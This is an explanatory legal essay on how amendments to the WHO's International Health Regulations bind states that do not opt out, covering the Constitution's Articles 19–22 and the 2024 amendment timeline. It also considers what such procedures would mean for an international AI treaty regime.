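# Tacit acceptance and opt-out procedures for amending the International Health Regulations, and what they imply for an international AI regime

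## What are the International Health Regulations, and how do states normally accept international rules?

The International Health Regulations (IHR, or the Regulations) are binding rules on how states detect, report and respond to health risks that cross borders. The first version dates from 1951. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the present version in 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak showed how outdated the old rules were, and amended it in 2014, 2022 and 2024.

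Most international agreements change only for the states that accept the change, but an amendment to the International Health Regulations can give a state new legal duties without its active consent. The amendment binds every state party (a state to which the Regulations apply) except those that give notice within a set period that they refuse it.

### The WHO and what the Regulations require

The WHO is the United Nations' specialised agency for health, founded in 1948. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), a treaty that every member has accepted, sets out its structure. The World Health Assembly (the Assembly) is the yearly meeting of all member states. It sets policy, approves the budget, appoints the Director-General and adopts the Regulations and their amendments. Each member sends at most three delegates, who under Article 11 should have technical competence in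 health and preferably come from the national health administration. The people who vote on a new health rule therefore mostly work for health ministries, not for the parliaments that would debate a treaty at home. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus since 2017, runs the permanent staff and sends states the official letters that start legal deadlines.

Sources disagree on how many members WHO has. WHO's *Countries* page lists 194. *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025, since updated), by the American health-policy organisation KFF, counts 193, because the United States announced on 22 January 2026 that its withdrawal was complete. WHO has questioned whether a state can leave while it still owes dues. Argentina has also given notice of withdrawal. In May 2026 the Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and decided that no further action was desirable at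 that stage, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Health Policy Watch reported that the compromise text did not formally recognise the departure.

A state need not belong to the WHO to be a party to the Regulations. In April 2026 the WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*, still listed 196 parties, consisting of the 194 WHO members, the Holy See and Liechtenstein. But Palestine had acceded in December 2025, bringing the total to 197. That total includes the United States, whose government says the Regulations no longer bind it.

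The duties mostly concern information and readiness. Each state keeps an office, the National IHR Focal Point, that the WHO can reach at any hour. Officials assess unusual events against a checklist annexed to the Regulations, and if an event may amount to an international emergency, they must tell the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, such as a press report, it asks the state concerned, which must send at least a first reply within 24 hours. States must also build and maintain "core capacities" to prevent, detect, assess and report health events. They have five years to do this, with extensions for those that can justify them.

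The Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", as Tedros did for COVID-19 in January 2020, after consulting the affected state and taking advice from an expert committee. The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". Either finding allows the Director-General to recommend measures to governments, but the Regulations define those recommendations as "non-binding advice", so the Director-General cannot order a state to close a border or lock down a city. States do have binding duties to watch for, report and prepare for health threats.

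### The ordinary route to a binding treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, is the standard account of how states take on treaty obligations. It describes a process with several stages, and a state can stop at any of them.

Negotiators first agree on a text and adopt it. At an international conference, adoption takes two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind any state. Governments then sign. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet commit a state to carry it out. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

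The next step is domestic approval, which national law governs. In many countries parliament votes on some agreements but not all. KFF notes that the United States became a party to earlier revisions of the Regulations through an executive agreement, which means that the president accepted them without asking two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Ratification is a separate, international act that follows domestic approval. The state formally declares to the others that it consents to the treaty, usually by depositing a document with whoever keeps the official copy. People often use "ratification" to mean the parliamentary vote, but a government can ratify without such a vote where its constitution allows, and a parliament's vote alone does not commit the state to the other parties.

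The last stage is entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding. The treaty normally sets the condition for this, often a minimum number of ratifications. If a state consents after the treaty has entered into force, the treaty binds it from the day it consents, unless the treaty sets another date.

The WHO can use this route too. Under Article 19 of the WHO Constitution, the Assembly can adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote, but the convention comes into force for each member only when that member accepts it "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Article 20 requires each member to act on the question of acceptance within 18 months, and a member that does not accept in that time must give the Director-General a statement of its reasons. A member that ignores this duty is still not bound by the convention.

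The Pandemic Agreement, a new WHO treaty on preparing for and responding to pandemics, is on this route now. The Assembly adopted it in May 2025, with 124 states in favour and 11 abstaining. States cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them, according to a WHO statement of February 2026, which allAfrica published as *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the 2026 Assembly and now hope to finish it for the next one, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026). The 2024 amendments to the Regulations went much faster. The Assembly adopted them on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025 without any state signing them.

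That comparison somewhat overstates the Regulations' advantage. The Pandemic Agreement is a new instrument, and it has been delayed so far because governments cannot agree on the text of an annex. Ratification has not started, so the case cannot show how much time ratification adds. The amendments were what remained of more than 300 proposals after negotiators had dropped or softened many of the contentious ones.

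### What happens when a treaty changes

Under the Vienna rules, an amendment works much like a new treaty. Every party has the right to take part in negotiating it. Under Article 40, the amending agreement "does not bind" a party that does not join it, and that party remains bound by the old text.

Suppose a treaty limits some emission to 10 units, and an amendment lowers the limit to 5. If states A and B accept the amendment and state C does not, the limit between A and B is 5. The limit between C and either of them is still 10, because that is the only version they share. If state D joins the treaty afterwards, it ordinarily joins the amended version, but the old one applies between D and C. With nearly 200 states, some of which take a decade to act on an amendment and some of which never do, two or three versions of a treaty can be in force at once for years.

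Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets default rules for amending multilateral treaties, which apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides". Article 11 lists signature, ratification and the other usual ways for a state to express consent, then adds "or by any other means if so agreed". Parties may therefore agree in advance that amendments will bind any state that does not object within a set period, a procedure known as tacit acceptance. WHO members agreed to it for certain health rules when they joined the organisation, in Articles 21 and 22 of its Constitution. Opt-out procedures are thus compatible with the ordinary law of treaties, and the argument over them concerns how much a state agreed to when it accepted the procedure.

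Silence also has legal effects elsewhere in treaty law. Under Article 20 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that does not object within twelve months to another state's reservation (a statement excluding or modifying part of a treaty for the state that makes it) has normally accepted it. Articles 35 and 36 cover states that are not party to a treaty. If the parties intend to give such a state a right, the law presumes its assent until it indicates otherwise, but they can impose an obligation on it only if it accepts expressly and in writing. Under an opt-out amendment procedure, by contrast, a state that stays silent can take on new obligations, though only if it has already accepted the procedure.

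### Binding by default

Ratification works like a workplace pension that employees must sign up for, while the Regulations work like one that enrols everybody and gives each person a month to opt out. Employees have the same choice under both schemes, but someone who does nothing ends up with a pension only under the second. The comparison is imperfect because an employee decides alone, whereas a state's health ministry may receive the notice without parliament ever hearing of it.

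*Notification* is the Director-General's letter telling states that the Assembly has adopted an amendment. (In the rules on outbreaks, the same word means a state's report to the WHO.) The period for objecting, now ten months for most states, runs from the date of the letter rather than from the Assembly's vote. *Rejection* is a state's notice under Article 61 of the Regulations that it refuses an amendment, or the Regulations as a whole. A *reservation*, under Article 62, is narrower, because the state accepts the amendment except for, or subject to, a stated point. *Entry into force* is the date from which the amendment binds the states that have not rejected it.

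An opt-out applies only to the state that uses it. However many governments reject an amendment to the Regulations, it still takes effect for the rest. Some treaties instead have a collective veto, under which an amendment fails for everyone if enough states object. If the Regulations had a veto set at one-third of their 197 parties, 66 objections would block an amendment. Under the current rules, the amendment would still take effect for the other 131 states. At the pension firm, a collective veto would cancel the scheme for all staff once a third of them had sent back the form.

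| How the amendment takes effect | A state that says nothing | A state that objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | stays under the old text | stays under the old text |
| Individual opt-out | comes under the new text | stays under the old text; the others move on |
| Collective veto | comes under the new text, unless enough others object | blocks the amendment for everyone if enough others join it; otherwise the new text binds it too |

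A treaty can combine the last two, so that an objection both counts towards the veto and exempts the state that made it. An individual opt-out is enough for a government that wants to keep a rule out of its own law. It does little for a government that fears how an international body will change if most other states give it new powers, because opting out, unlike a successful veto, does not stop those states from doing so.

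Rules on artificial intelligence may need changing more often than rules on quarantine. Suppose a treaty covered only AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation, the treaty would not cover those models until the parties changed the threshold. Under an opt-out procedure, the change could bind nearly every party within about a year of the vote, whereas under ratification each government would act in its own time or not at all. But the opt-out procedure would work equally well for an amendment that let international inspectors into data centres or required a licence to train a new model. A parliament that had approved the original treaty might learn of the new power after the deadline for refusing it had passed. Mandate expansion is this kind of growth in what an international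 body may regulate or require, beyond what states first agreed. Can an AI regime keep its rules current without also gaining powers that no parliament has approved?

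## Which health rules can be made without ratification, and why?

In 1946, the founders of the WHO wanted an organisation that could keep its health rules up to date, but some of the negotiating governments did not want it to be able to legislate for them. The founders therefore sorted rules by subject. On five technical subjects, the World Health Assembly can make rules that bind every member that does not reject them in time. On all other health matters, it can adopt a treaty, which binds only the states that accept it, or make a non-binding recommendation.

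### Three routes to binding law

The treaty route, under Article 19 of the WHO Constitution, is open on any matter within the WHO's competence. The opt-out route, under Articles 21 and 22, is open only for regulations on five subjects:

- sanitary and quarantine requirements, and other procedures meant to stop disease spreading between countries
- names for diseases, causes of death and public health practices
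- standards for diagnostic procedures in international use
- standards for the safety, purity and potency of medicines, vaccines and similar products in international trade
- the advertising and labelling of those products

The Assembly has used only the first two of these powers and has never made regulations on diagnostics, drug quality or drug advertising. The International Health Regulations rest on the first power, and the Nomenclature Regulations, which commit members to common names for diseases and causes of death, rest on the second. The first Assembly adopted the Nomenclature Regulations as WHO Regulations No. 1, and the current version took effect for most members on 1 January 1968, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *WHO Nomenclature Regulations, 1967*.

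Adopting a regulation takes fewer votes than adopting a convention. Article 60 requires two-thirds of the members present and voting for a convention, but regulations are not on its list of questions that need two-thirds, so a simple majority is enough unless the Assembly decides otherwise. If all 194 members voted, a convention would need 130 votes and a regulation only 98, even though the regulation would bind every member that failed to object and the convention would not yet bind anyone. In practice members look for consensus, as they did in June 2024.

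Under Article 73, an amendment to the Constitution needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, each through its own constitutional procedure. It then comes into force for every member, including those that voted against it and never accepted it. In one respect this is harder on a dissenting state than the opt-out for health regulations, because the state cannot refuse the amendment and can only leave. The Constitution has no clause on leaving, so when the US Congress approved membership in June 1948, it reserved a right to withdraw on one year's notice. Congress also recorded its understanding that nothing in the Constitution commits the United States "to enact any specific legislative program".

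### Why the founders chose an opt-out

Before the WHO existed, governments dealt with epidemics by treaty. European states began this in the mid-nineteenth century with the first International Sanitary Conventions, which aimed mainly to keep cholera, and later plague and yellow fever, out of Europe (Phelan and Gostin, 2025, *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*). Every revision required a conference and then a round of ratifications, and a state that did not ratify the newest convention stayed under an older one or outside the system.

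The 1969 version of the Regulations replaced a series of earlier agreements, which it lists (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971). The list starts with a Paris convention of 1903, followed by conventions of 1912 and 1926 and a separate one for air travel in 1933. Governments modified the 1926 and 1933 texts in 1944, and in 1946 they signed two protocols to prolong the 1944 versions. The WHO secretariat's *Reservations to the International Health Regulations* (2005) calls the old conventions "largely ineffective", partly because states applied them so unevenly.

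The Technical Preparatory Committee, a group of experts, drafted the WHO Constitution in the spring of 1946, and a conference in New York completed it that July. The US Social Security Administration reported that the committee based everything except the preamble on a United States document, but this does not show who first proposed the opt-out. According to the secretariat's 2005 paper, Article 22 was among the most debated items in the drafting, and some delegations saw tacit approval and opting out as an infringement of state sovereignty.

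In 1951, the World Health Assembly used its new power to adopt rules without ratification and passed the International Sanitary Regulations, the forerunner of today's rules. The drafters explained, in a passage that Phelan and Gostin quote, that advances in medicine and transport made flexible rules necessary. The older system, "with its cumbrous procedure of special international conferences and ratifications", could not supply them, but the Assembly could now adapt the rules "promptly and continually".

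The drafters avoided ratification partly for speed and partly because they wanted the 1951 Regulations, which replaced 13 earlier agreements, to apply everywhere in the same form. The Assembly therefore took control of reservations too. A reservation was not valid until the Assembly accepted it, and until then the Regulations did not apply to the state that had made it. Twenty-five states still made reservations. The Assembly worked through their objections with them, and over the years several states withdrew or narrowed their reservations.

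### How long did states have to object?

The Constitution leaves the length of the opt-out period to the Assembly. Before the 2022 change it was 18 months, which was long by the WHO's historical standards, although critics of the change treat it as the normal allowance. The 1951 and 1969 Regulations each gave states nine months, and the amendments in between gave them less. The United Nations Treaty Series' *International Sanitary Regulations* (1971) reprints five amendments from 1956 to 1965, four allowing three months and one allowing six.

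| Rules | Adopted | Months to object | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Sanitary Regulations | May 1951 | 9 | October 1952 |
| Smallpox vaccination certificate | May 1956 | 3 | October 1956 |
| End of special controls on pilgrims | May 1956 | 6 | January 1957 |
| Aircraft health declaration | May 1960 | 3 | January 1961 |
| Reporting of imported cases | May 1963 | 3 | October 1963 |
| Mosquito control, vaccination certificates | May 1965 | 3 | January 1966 |
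| International Health Regulations (1969) | July 1969 | 9 | January 1971 |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | May 2005 | 18 | June 2007 |
| Yellow fever certificates | May 2014 | 18 | July 2016 |
| Shorter amendment periods | May 2022 | 18 | May 2024 |
| Pandemic emergencies, health products, finance | June 2024 | 10 | September 2025 |

The current ten-month period is longer than any the Assembly set for these rules in the 1950s and 1960s. The 1969 text did include 18 months, but as an extension that a state could claim for its overseas territories.

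Most of the amendments that states had three months to refuse were small. One redesigned a certificate, and another reworded a form for aircraft crews. It is fairer to compare the ten months for the 2024 package with the nine months that states had to consider a whole set of regulations, and the two periods are about the same. Still, not all the early amendments were clerical. The 1963 amendment, which states had three months to refuse, created a new duty to telegraph the WHO within 24 hours of learning that a case of a listed disease had arrived from abroad.

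Governments that cared about an amendment seem to have been able to use the opt-out procedure. The 1963 amendment came into force for most states that October, but not until early 1964 for Indonesia, the Soviet Union and India. India attached a reservation that let it treat an entire country as infected with yellow fever after a single reported case.

### How far has Article 21(a) stretched?

The 1951 Regulations covered six diseases: plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. The Assembly dropped typhus and relapsing fever in 1969 and smallpox in 1981, which left three. Most of the rules concerned what officials could do at ports, airports and borders. The 1969 text, for instance, included a quarantine requirement that let them isolate a passenger from a ship with smallpox on board for up to 14 days.

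The 2005 revision dropped the list of diseases and extended the Regulations to all health hazards. It also required states to build up surveillance and response throughout their territory, not only at borders. The 2024 amendments added two subjects that seem even further from quarantine. States undertook to work together on fair access to "health products", such as vaccines, tests and treatments, during emergencies, and to maintain or increase funding.

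Phelan and Gostin argue that these changes confirm a broad reading of Article 21(a), which they also support with the drafting history. The 1946 committee discussed whether the list of subjects was restrictive and concluded that the power "should be inclusive of all the subjects upon which" the Assembly might act. The final text then added the word "sanitary", which historically meant health and freedom from disease in general. In their view, the 2005 revision set a precedent and the 2024 amendments resolved the remaining doubt, because members adopted the provisions on health products after an expert committee reviewing the proposals had asked whether such provisions fell within scope.

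A narrower reading starts from the wording of Article 21(a), which covers sanitary and quarantine requirements "and other procedures designed to prevent the international spread of disease". Lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. On that approach, "other procedures" means measures of the same kind as quarantine, such as inspection, isolation, certificates and reporting. Article 21 deals with medicines and vaccines in separate paragraphs on quality standards and advertising, neither of which mentions who should get the products or who should pay. Article 19 already lets the Assembly write a treaty on any health matter. If Article 21(a) covered everything that might help to stop an epidemic, it is hard to see why the founders included a list, especially when some of them objected to opting out.

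The disagreement is about whether "designed to prevent" describes a purpose or a type of measure. If it describes a purpose, vaccine-sharing easily qualifies, since a country that gets doses early will export fewer infections. But rules on sick pay or on how farmers keep poultry would qualify too. If it describes a type of measure, sick pay is excluded, and so, arguably, are the domestic duties in the 2005 regulations, although no WHO member opted out of those regulations. After nearly two decades of practice, it is hard to argue that the Assembly went too far in 2005.

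The argument that the 2024 amendments settled the matter for health products and finance is weaker. Later practice counts in treaty interpretation only if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. When the Assembly adopted the amendments, 35 member states spoke in support, Slovakia spoke against, and five reserved their position. Most said nothing individually, though three regional groups also spoke in favour. Some governments, including the United States, later rejected the amendments. A state's support for the text also does not show that it accepted a particular theory of the Assembly's powers.

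The argument has other weak points. The expert committee's doubt concerned the scope of the Regulations, which the Assembly can widen by amending them. Article 21 is part of the Constitution, so widening it requires the much harder Article 73 procedure. The 1946 sentence is also ambiguous, because a list that includes every subject on which the Assembly may act could equally well be complete, and therefore closed. The new duties are soft too. The commitment on health products is subject to national law and available resources, so a sceptical government could choose not to object to it without conceding much. Gostin sat on the expert committee and Phelan advised member states on the negotiations, so they are well informed but not disinterested.

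The Pandemic Agreement is perhaps the best evidence that governments still see a limit on which health rules can be made without ratification, or at least want one. During the negotiations they kept open the option of adopting it as a regulation under Article 21, but they eventually used Article 19.

### Who could rule on the limit?

The International Court of Justice could formally decide whether a health regulation falls within Article 21 of the WHO Constitution, which lists the subjects the Health Assembly can regulate. Under Article 75, a dispute about the Constitution goes to the Court if neither negotiation nor the Assembly has settled it, unless the parties agree on another method. Under Article 76, the WHO can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question within its competence. In 1996 the Court refused a WHO request for an opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons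 because the question fell outside the WHO's activities. No state appears to have brought a dispute over Article 21 to the Court.

In practice the Assembly judges its own powers, as its reading of Article 22 illustrates. On its face, that article keeps a regulation from coming into force for any member that makes a reservation, but since 1951 the Assembly had let regulations take effect for such members if it accepted their reservations. When negotiators revised the Regulations in November 2004, some delegates objected that this practice conflicted with the Constitution. The WHO secretariat answered that the Assembly had a general authority to interpret the Constitution and, on a reasonable analysis, had been exercising it in 1951. Article 60 lists the questions that require a two-thirds majority, and interpretation, like the adoption of regulations, is not among them. The same simple majority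 that adopts a regulation could therefore also decide that the Assembly was entitled to adopt it.

A government that thinks the Assembly has exceeded its authority can reject the amendment in time, which is easier than suing. That is probably why there has been no court case. It also means that the limit of the Assembly's authority stays undefined, because a rejection exempts the objecting state and leaves the amendment in force for everyone else. The amendment then becomes an argument for the next one, as the 2005 revision did for the 2024 amendments.

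### How fast is each route?

The 2024 amendments entered into force for most parties less than 16 months after adoption. The Director-General took almost four of those months to send the letter that starts the waiting period, compared with three days in 2022. The older, longer periods still applied to the four states that had rejected the 2022 change, and WHO (2024) gave 19 September 2026 as the date of entry into force for them.

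The Pandemic Agreement still lacks its annex, and once that is finished it will need 60 ratifications to take effect. At their ninth meeting on the annex, in November 2026, negotiators reported progress on both pathogen access and benefit-sharing but did not finish. They plan three more sessions, in January, February and March, according to an AFP story, Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Read literally, Article 20 gives members 18 months to act on a convention, and that period ended in November 2026, before any state could sign.

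Constitutional amendments have been slower still. In May 1998 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Executive Board, the smaller body that prepares its work, from 32 seats to 34. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to articles 24 and 25 of the Constitution*, the change came into force more than seven years later, on 15 September 2005, when Austria accepted it. It then applied to every member, including the United States, which is not on the list of states that had accepted it.

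A May 1978 amendment to the WHO Constitution would make the Arabic text as authoritative as the five existing language versions. After 48 years, it is not in force. The United Nations' *Amendment to article 74 of the Constitution of the World Health Organization* lists 112 acceptances, about 18 short of the required two-thirds.

Thirty-five states had accepted the Arabic amendment by September 1987, but no others did for almost eleven years. Another 77 accepted between July 1998 and January 2008, and none has since. Acceptances resumed just after the Assembly adopted the Executive Board amendment, and about half of the 77 states filed acceptances of both amendments on the same day. It looks as though ministries had neglected the old amendment rather than opposed it, and dealt with it because the new one had arrived. Article 73 treats a state's failure to respond as refusal, whereas Article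 22 would have treated it as acceptance. For changes that few governments care about, that difference can explain most of the gap in speed.

When governments care about a rule, the time goes into agreeing on its text, and an opt-out doesn't shorten that. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes the September 2026 talks on the pandemic annex. Delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a state must do when it detects one, which laboratories and sequence databases take part, and to whom an advisory group should report. Several delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. A regulation under Article 21 would have raised the same questions.

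General hostility to pandemic rules does not explain the delay well either. On 12 October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to 3, with only the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against it (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*).

The two pandemic instruments also differed in content from the start. Negotiators worked on the 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement at the same time, and much of the hardest material went into the Agreement, including pathogen-sharing, technology transfer and the spread of vaccine manufacturing to more countries. The amendments were fast partly because they covered less. Even so, they took about two years to negotiate, which the 16-month figure excludes, and members adopted them only on the last day of the 2024 Assembly, when the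 talks were close to collapse.

Ratification need not take very long when enough governments want the treaty. The WHO's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, an Article 19 treaty, entered into force in February 2005, 21 months after its adoption. That was about half a year longer than the 2024 amendments took. But the convention needed only 40 ratifications to enter into force, and at first it applied only to the states that had ratified it, whereas the amendments took effect for most of the world on a single day.

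The opt-out procedure also cannot make governments act. In 1995 WHO members called for a revision of the Regulations, which by then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The Assembly could have brought new rules into force within a year or two of agreeing on them, but it did not adopt the revision until 2005, after the SARS outbreak.

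## How does an amendment come to bind a state that says nothing?

A state that does not respond to an amendment to the International Health Regulations loses the right to reject it ten months after the Director-General notifies states of its adoption, and is bound by it after twelve months. Article 55 covers how states propose and adopt amendments, and Articles 59 to 64 cover what a state can do afterwards. The World Health Assembly's 2022 resolution, *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, gave most of these articles their current form and shortened both periods so that later changes would take effect sooner.

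### From proposal to entry into force

Any state party or the Director-General can propose an amendment. The Director-General must send the text to every state party at least four months before the Assembly that is to consider it. In 2022 the WHO sent out a set of American proposals on 20 January (WHO, 2022), two days before the deadline for the Assembly that opened on 22 May.

The Assembly's vote settles an amendment's wording, but the deadlines run from the Director-General's notification, and the Regulations do not specify how soon it must be sent. The 2022 notification, reprinted in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), went out three days after the vote, while the 2024 notification took 110 days.

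A government then has ten months to reject the amendment, make a reservation, or declare that it needs longer to change its own laws. It can also accept in writing, as China did in August 2025, but it is equally bound if it says nothing. A notice counts from the day the Director-General receives it. A rejection or reservation that arrives after the deadline "shall have no effect", and Article 59 makes no exception for parliamentary recesses or administrative mistakes.

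An amendment enters into force two months after the deadline for refusing it, so a government that discovers in the eleventh month what it has agreed to can no longer refuse, even though the amendment does not bind it yet.

Article 59 also gives a state up to 12 more months if it cannot adjust its laws and administration by the date of entry into force, provided that within the same ten months it sends the Director-General a declaration of what remains to be done. Eight states sent such declarations about the 2024 amendments. The extra time applies only to the domestic changes, and the amendment still enters into force on the ordinary date. Some governments seem to have read more into it. Croatia asked the WHO to postpone "the application" of the amendments, and Malta asked it to grant an extension, although Article 59 does not give anyone the job of granting one. In practice the difference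 may be small, because it would be odd to accuse a state of failing to set up a new national authority during the year it had to do so.

The procedure applies even to states that never joined the WHO. The Holy See and Liechtenstein have not accepted the WHO Constitution, which contains the opt-out clause, and became parties to the Regulations by expressly accepting them. But under Article 55, amendments come into force for "all States Parties on the same terms", so these two must also object in time if they want to stay under the old text.

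### Rejecting everything, or only a part

A state that rejects an amendment under Article 61 need not give reasons, and Italy gave none in its letter of July 2025. Other governments have no right to object to a rejection, and the Assembly does not vote on it.

A state that rejects only part of an amendment faces a longer process. Article 62 treats a partial rejection as a reservation, which must not be incompatible with the object and purpose of the Regulations. The Director-General circulates the reservation, and the other parties have three months to object. If fewer than a third object, the reservation counts as accepted, and the amendment enters into force for the reserving state without the part it rejected.

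If a third of states object to a reservation, the Director-General invites the state that made it to withdraw it within three months. A state that does not withdraw can ask the Review Committee, a panel of experts, for an opinion on the reservation's practical effects. The reservation then goes to the Assembly, which can refuse it by majority vote, but only for being incompatible with the purpose of the Regulations.

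Silence therefore also favours the reserving state, because every government that does not answer the Director-General's letter makes the reservation more likely to stand. The threshold of a third is high. When the United States accepted the 2005 Regulations, it reserved the right to leave some duties to its states under its federal system. Iran formally objected that this undermined the whole instrument, but no other state filed an objection, and the reservation stood.

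Even if the Assembly votes against a reservation, the amendment does not enter into force for the reserving state until that state withdraws the reservation. A state that keeps its reservation is therefore in the same position as one that rejected the whole amendment. A government can be bound against its will only if it misses the deadline for rejecting the amendment or entering a reservation.

Somewhat perversely, a government that dislikes one sentence can reject the entire package with a short letter that nobody may question, but accepting everything except that sentence exposes it to objections and possibly a vote. It also has to wait longer for the amendments to take effect. Switzerland accepted the 2024 amendments in July 2025 with a reservation about managing misinformation. Most other parties had until 8 November to object, so the amendments could not take effect for Switzerland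 on 19 September, when they did for most of the world.

A state may be able to get around this by rejecting only part of a package. Article 61 covers the rejection of "an amendment", and the 2024 package changed 30 articles and added two. If each change is a separate amendment, a government could reject the new article on finance outright and nobody could review its decision. The Director-General's letter on the package fits that reading, since it referred to states that wished to reject "any of the amendments". But the WHO's list of parties showed the process for Switzerland as still pending in November 2025, which suggests that the WHO treats the package as one amendment. The question has not come up, because the states that rejected the 2024 amendments rejected all of them.

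### Why silence is harder to undo than refusal

A state can withdraw a rejection at any time without anyone's permission. Under Article 63, the amendment binds the state from the day the Director-General receives notice of the withdrawal, unless the general date of entry into force is still to come or the state adds a reservation, which then has to go through the process in Article 62.

A state that let the deadline pass has no comparable right. Articles 61 and 62 accept only notices that arrive in time, and Article 63 covers the withdrawal of rejections and reservations, which a silent state has not made. Müller and Behrendt (2024), in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, think the Assembly broke the rules when it adopted the 2024 amendments, and Finch, Halabi and Gostin (2024), in *Is the Pace of IHR Reform Legal?*, defend the process, but all of them write that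 amendments automatically bind every state that does not opt out within the set time.

A WHO member that stayed silent would probably struggle to leave the Regulations altogether. Article 64 lets a party that is not a WHO member withdraw on six months' notice, but the Regulations have no such clause for members. Since the drafters wrote an exit for one group, it is hard to argue that they simply forgot the other. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, Article 44 of that convention would normally require the state to leave the whole treaty, not just drop the amendment it regretted.

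A state may also be able to leave the Regulations indirectly, by resigning from the WHO and then, as a party that is not a member, giving six months' notice under Article 64. Phelan and Gostin separate the requirements for leaving the WHO from a state's position as a party to the Regulations, so resignation alone would not be enough. The wording of Article 64 seems to permit the second step, but the notice clause comes straight after one on non-members that choose to join the Regulations, and its drafters were probably not thinking of former members. The United States, which says that the Regulations no longer bind it, is the obvious test case.

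Otherwise, the state can propose a new amendment to reverse the old one. The proposal needs four months' notice and a majority at the yearly Assembly, and the new amendment cannot take effect for another twelve months.

The asymmetry makes more sense when compared with ratification. A government that ratifies a treaty cannot undo its ratification the following year and has to use whatever exit the treaty provides. The Regulations make silence equally final. Unlike ratification, though, silence can be accidental, because a ministry can easily fail to answer a letter.

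Rejection is therefore the safe choice for a government in doubt, because it can reverse a rejection in a day but may be unable to withdraw once its silence has bound it. Several governments drew this conclusion in 2025, and Austria told the WHO that its rejection was "of preliminary nature" until its parliament had voted. An opt-out procedure should produce near-universal membership because most governments do nothing, but if silence is final, attentive governments have a reason to reject an amendment before they have decided whether they want it.

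Under these Regulations, a state that becomes bound by staying silent faces limited consequences. Another state can take it to binding arbitration only if it has agreed to arbitration, and many of the duties added in 2024 depend on available resources. A government that regretted its silence could therefore delay compliance without much risk. The same procedure would have more serious consequences in a regime with inspectors or penalties.

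### The 2024 amendments, date by date

The WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, a letter dated 19 September 2024, gave two sets of deadlines.

| Step | Most states | States that had rejected the 2022 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1 June 2024 | 1 June 2024 |
| Notification | 19 September 2024 | 19 September 2024 |
| Last day to reject, make a reservation or declare a delay | 19 July 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
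| Entry into force for states that did not reject | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2026 |
| Latest end of domestic adjustment, if declared | 19 September 2026 | 19 September 2027 |

The four states in the right-hand column (Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia) still had 18 months to refuse and 24 months before entry into force. A state that refuses a change to the procedure keeps the old procedure for every later amendment until it withdraws its rejection.

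We can't assume that the 2024 amendments bound all four in September 2026. The Netherlands had rejected them in February 2025, more than a year before its deadline, because its parliament would not finish in time. Nass (2026), in *Who Else Rejected the 2024 IHR Amendments?*, reports that New Zealand and Slovakia rejected them in March 2026, but Nass is an activist who relied partly on a chatbot's answers, so those two rejections need better confirmation.

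The notification came 110 days after adoption because the Director-General first had to make the texts in the six official languages match. In *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), the resolution that adopted the package, the World Health Assembly asked for "prompt notification", but only after he had done this and had let states check the texts. Negotiators had finished the text the day the Assembly adopted it, so nobody had done this work beforehand. The WHO sent out the six versions on 17 July and gave states until 16 August to comment. Ten did, and the WHO made some adjustments.

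Because of the delay, a government that started reading on the day of adoption had more than 13 months before the July 2025 deadline. It would have had little more than ten if the Director-General had written within days, as in 2022. The language work also went on for longer than a reader of the letter would expect. When the amendments took effect in September 2025, the WHO had still not published corrected versions in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, although all six texts are equally authentic and the deadline for refusing the amendments had passed two months earlier.

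### Did states get the 2024 text in time?

Article 55 requires the Director-General to communicate "the text of any proposed amendment" four months before the Assembly. Lawyers disagree about whether the WHO did this in 2024.

In May 2022 the Assembly set up a working group, open to all parties, to negotiate a wider set of amendments, and invited proposals by the end of September. PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, reported that the proposals covered 33 of the 66 articles and five of the nine annexes, and that all member states received them by email on 16 November 2022 in every official language.

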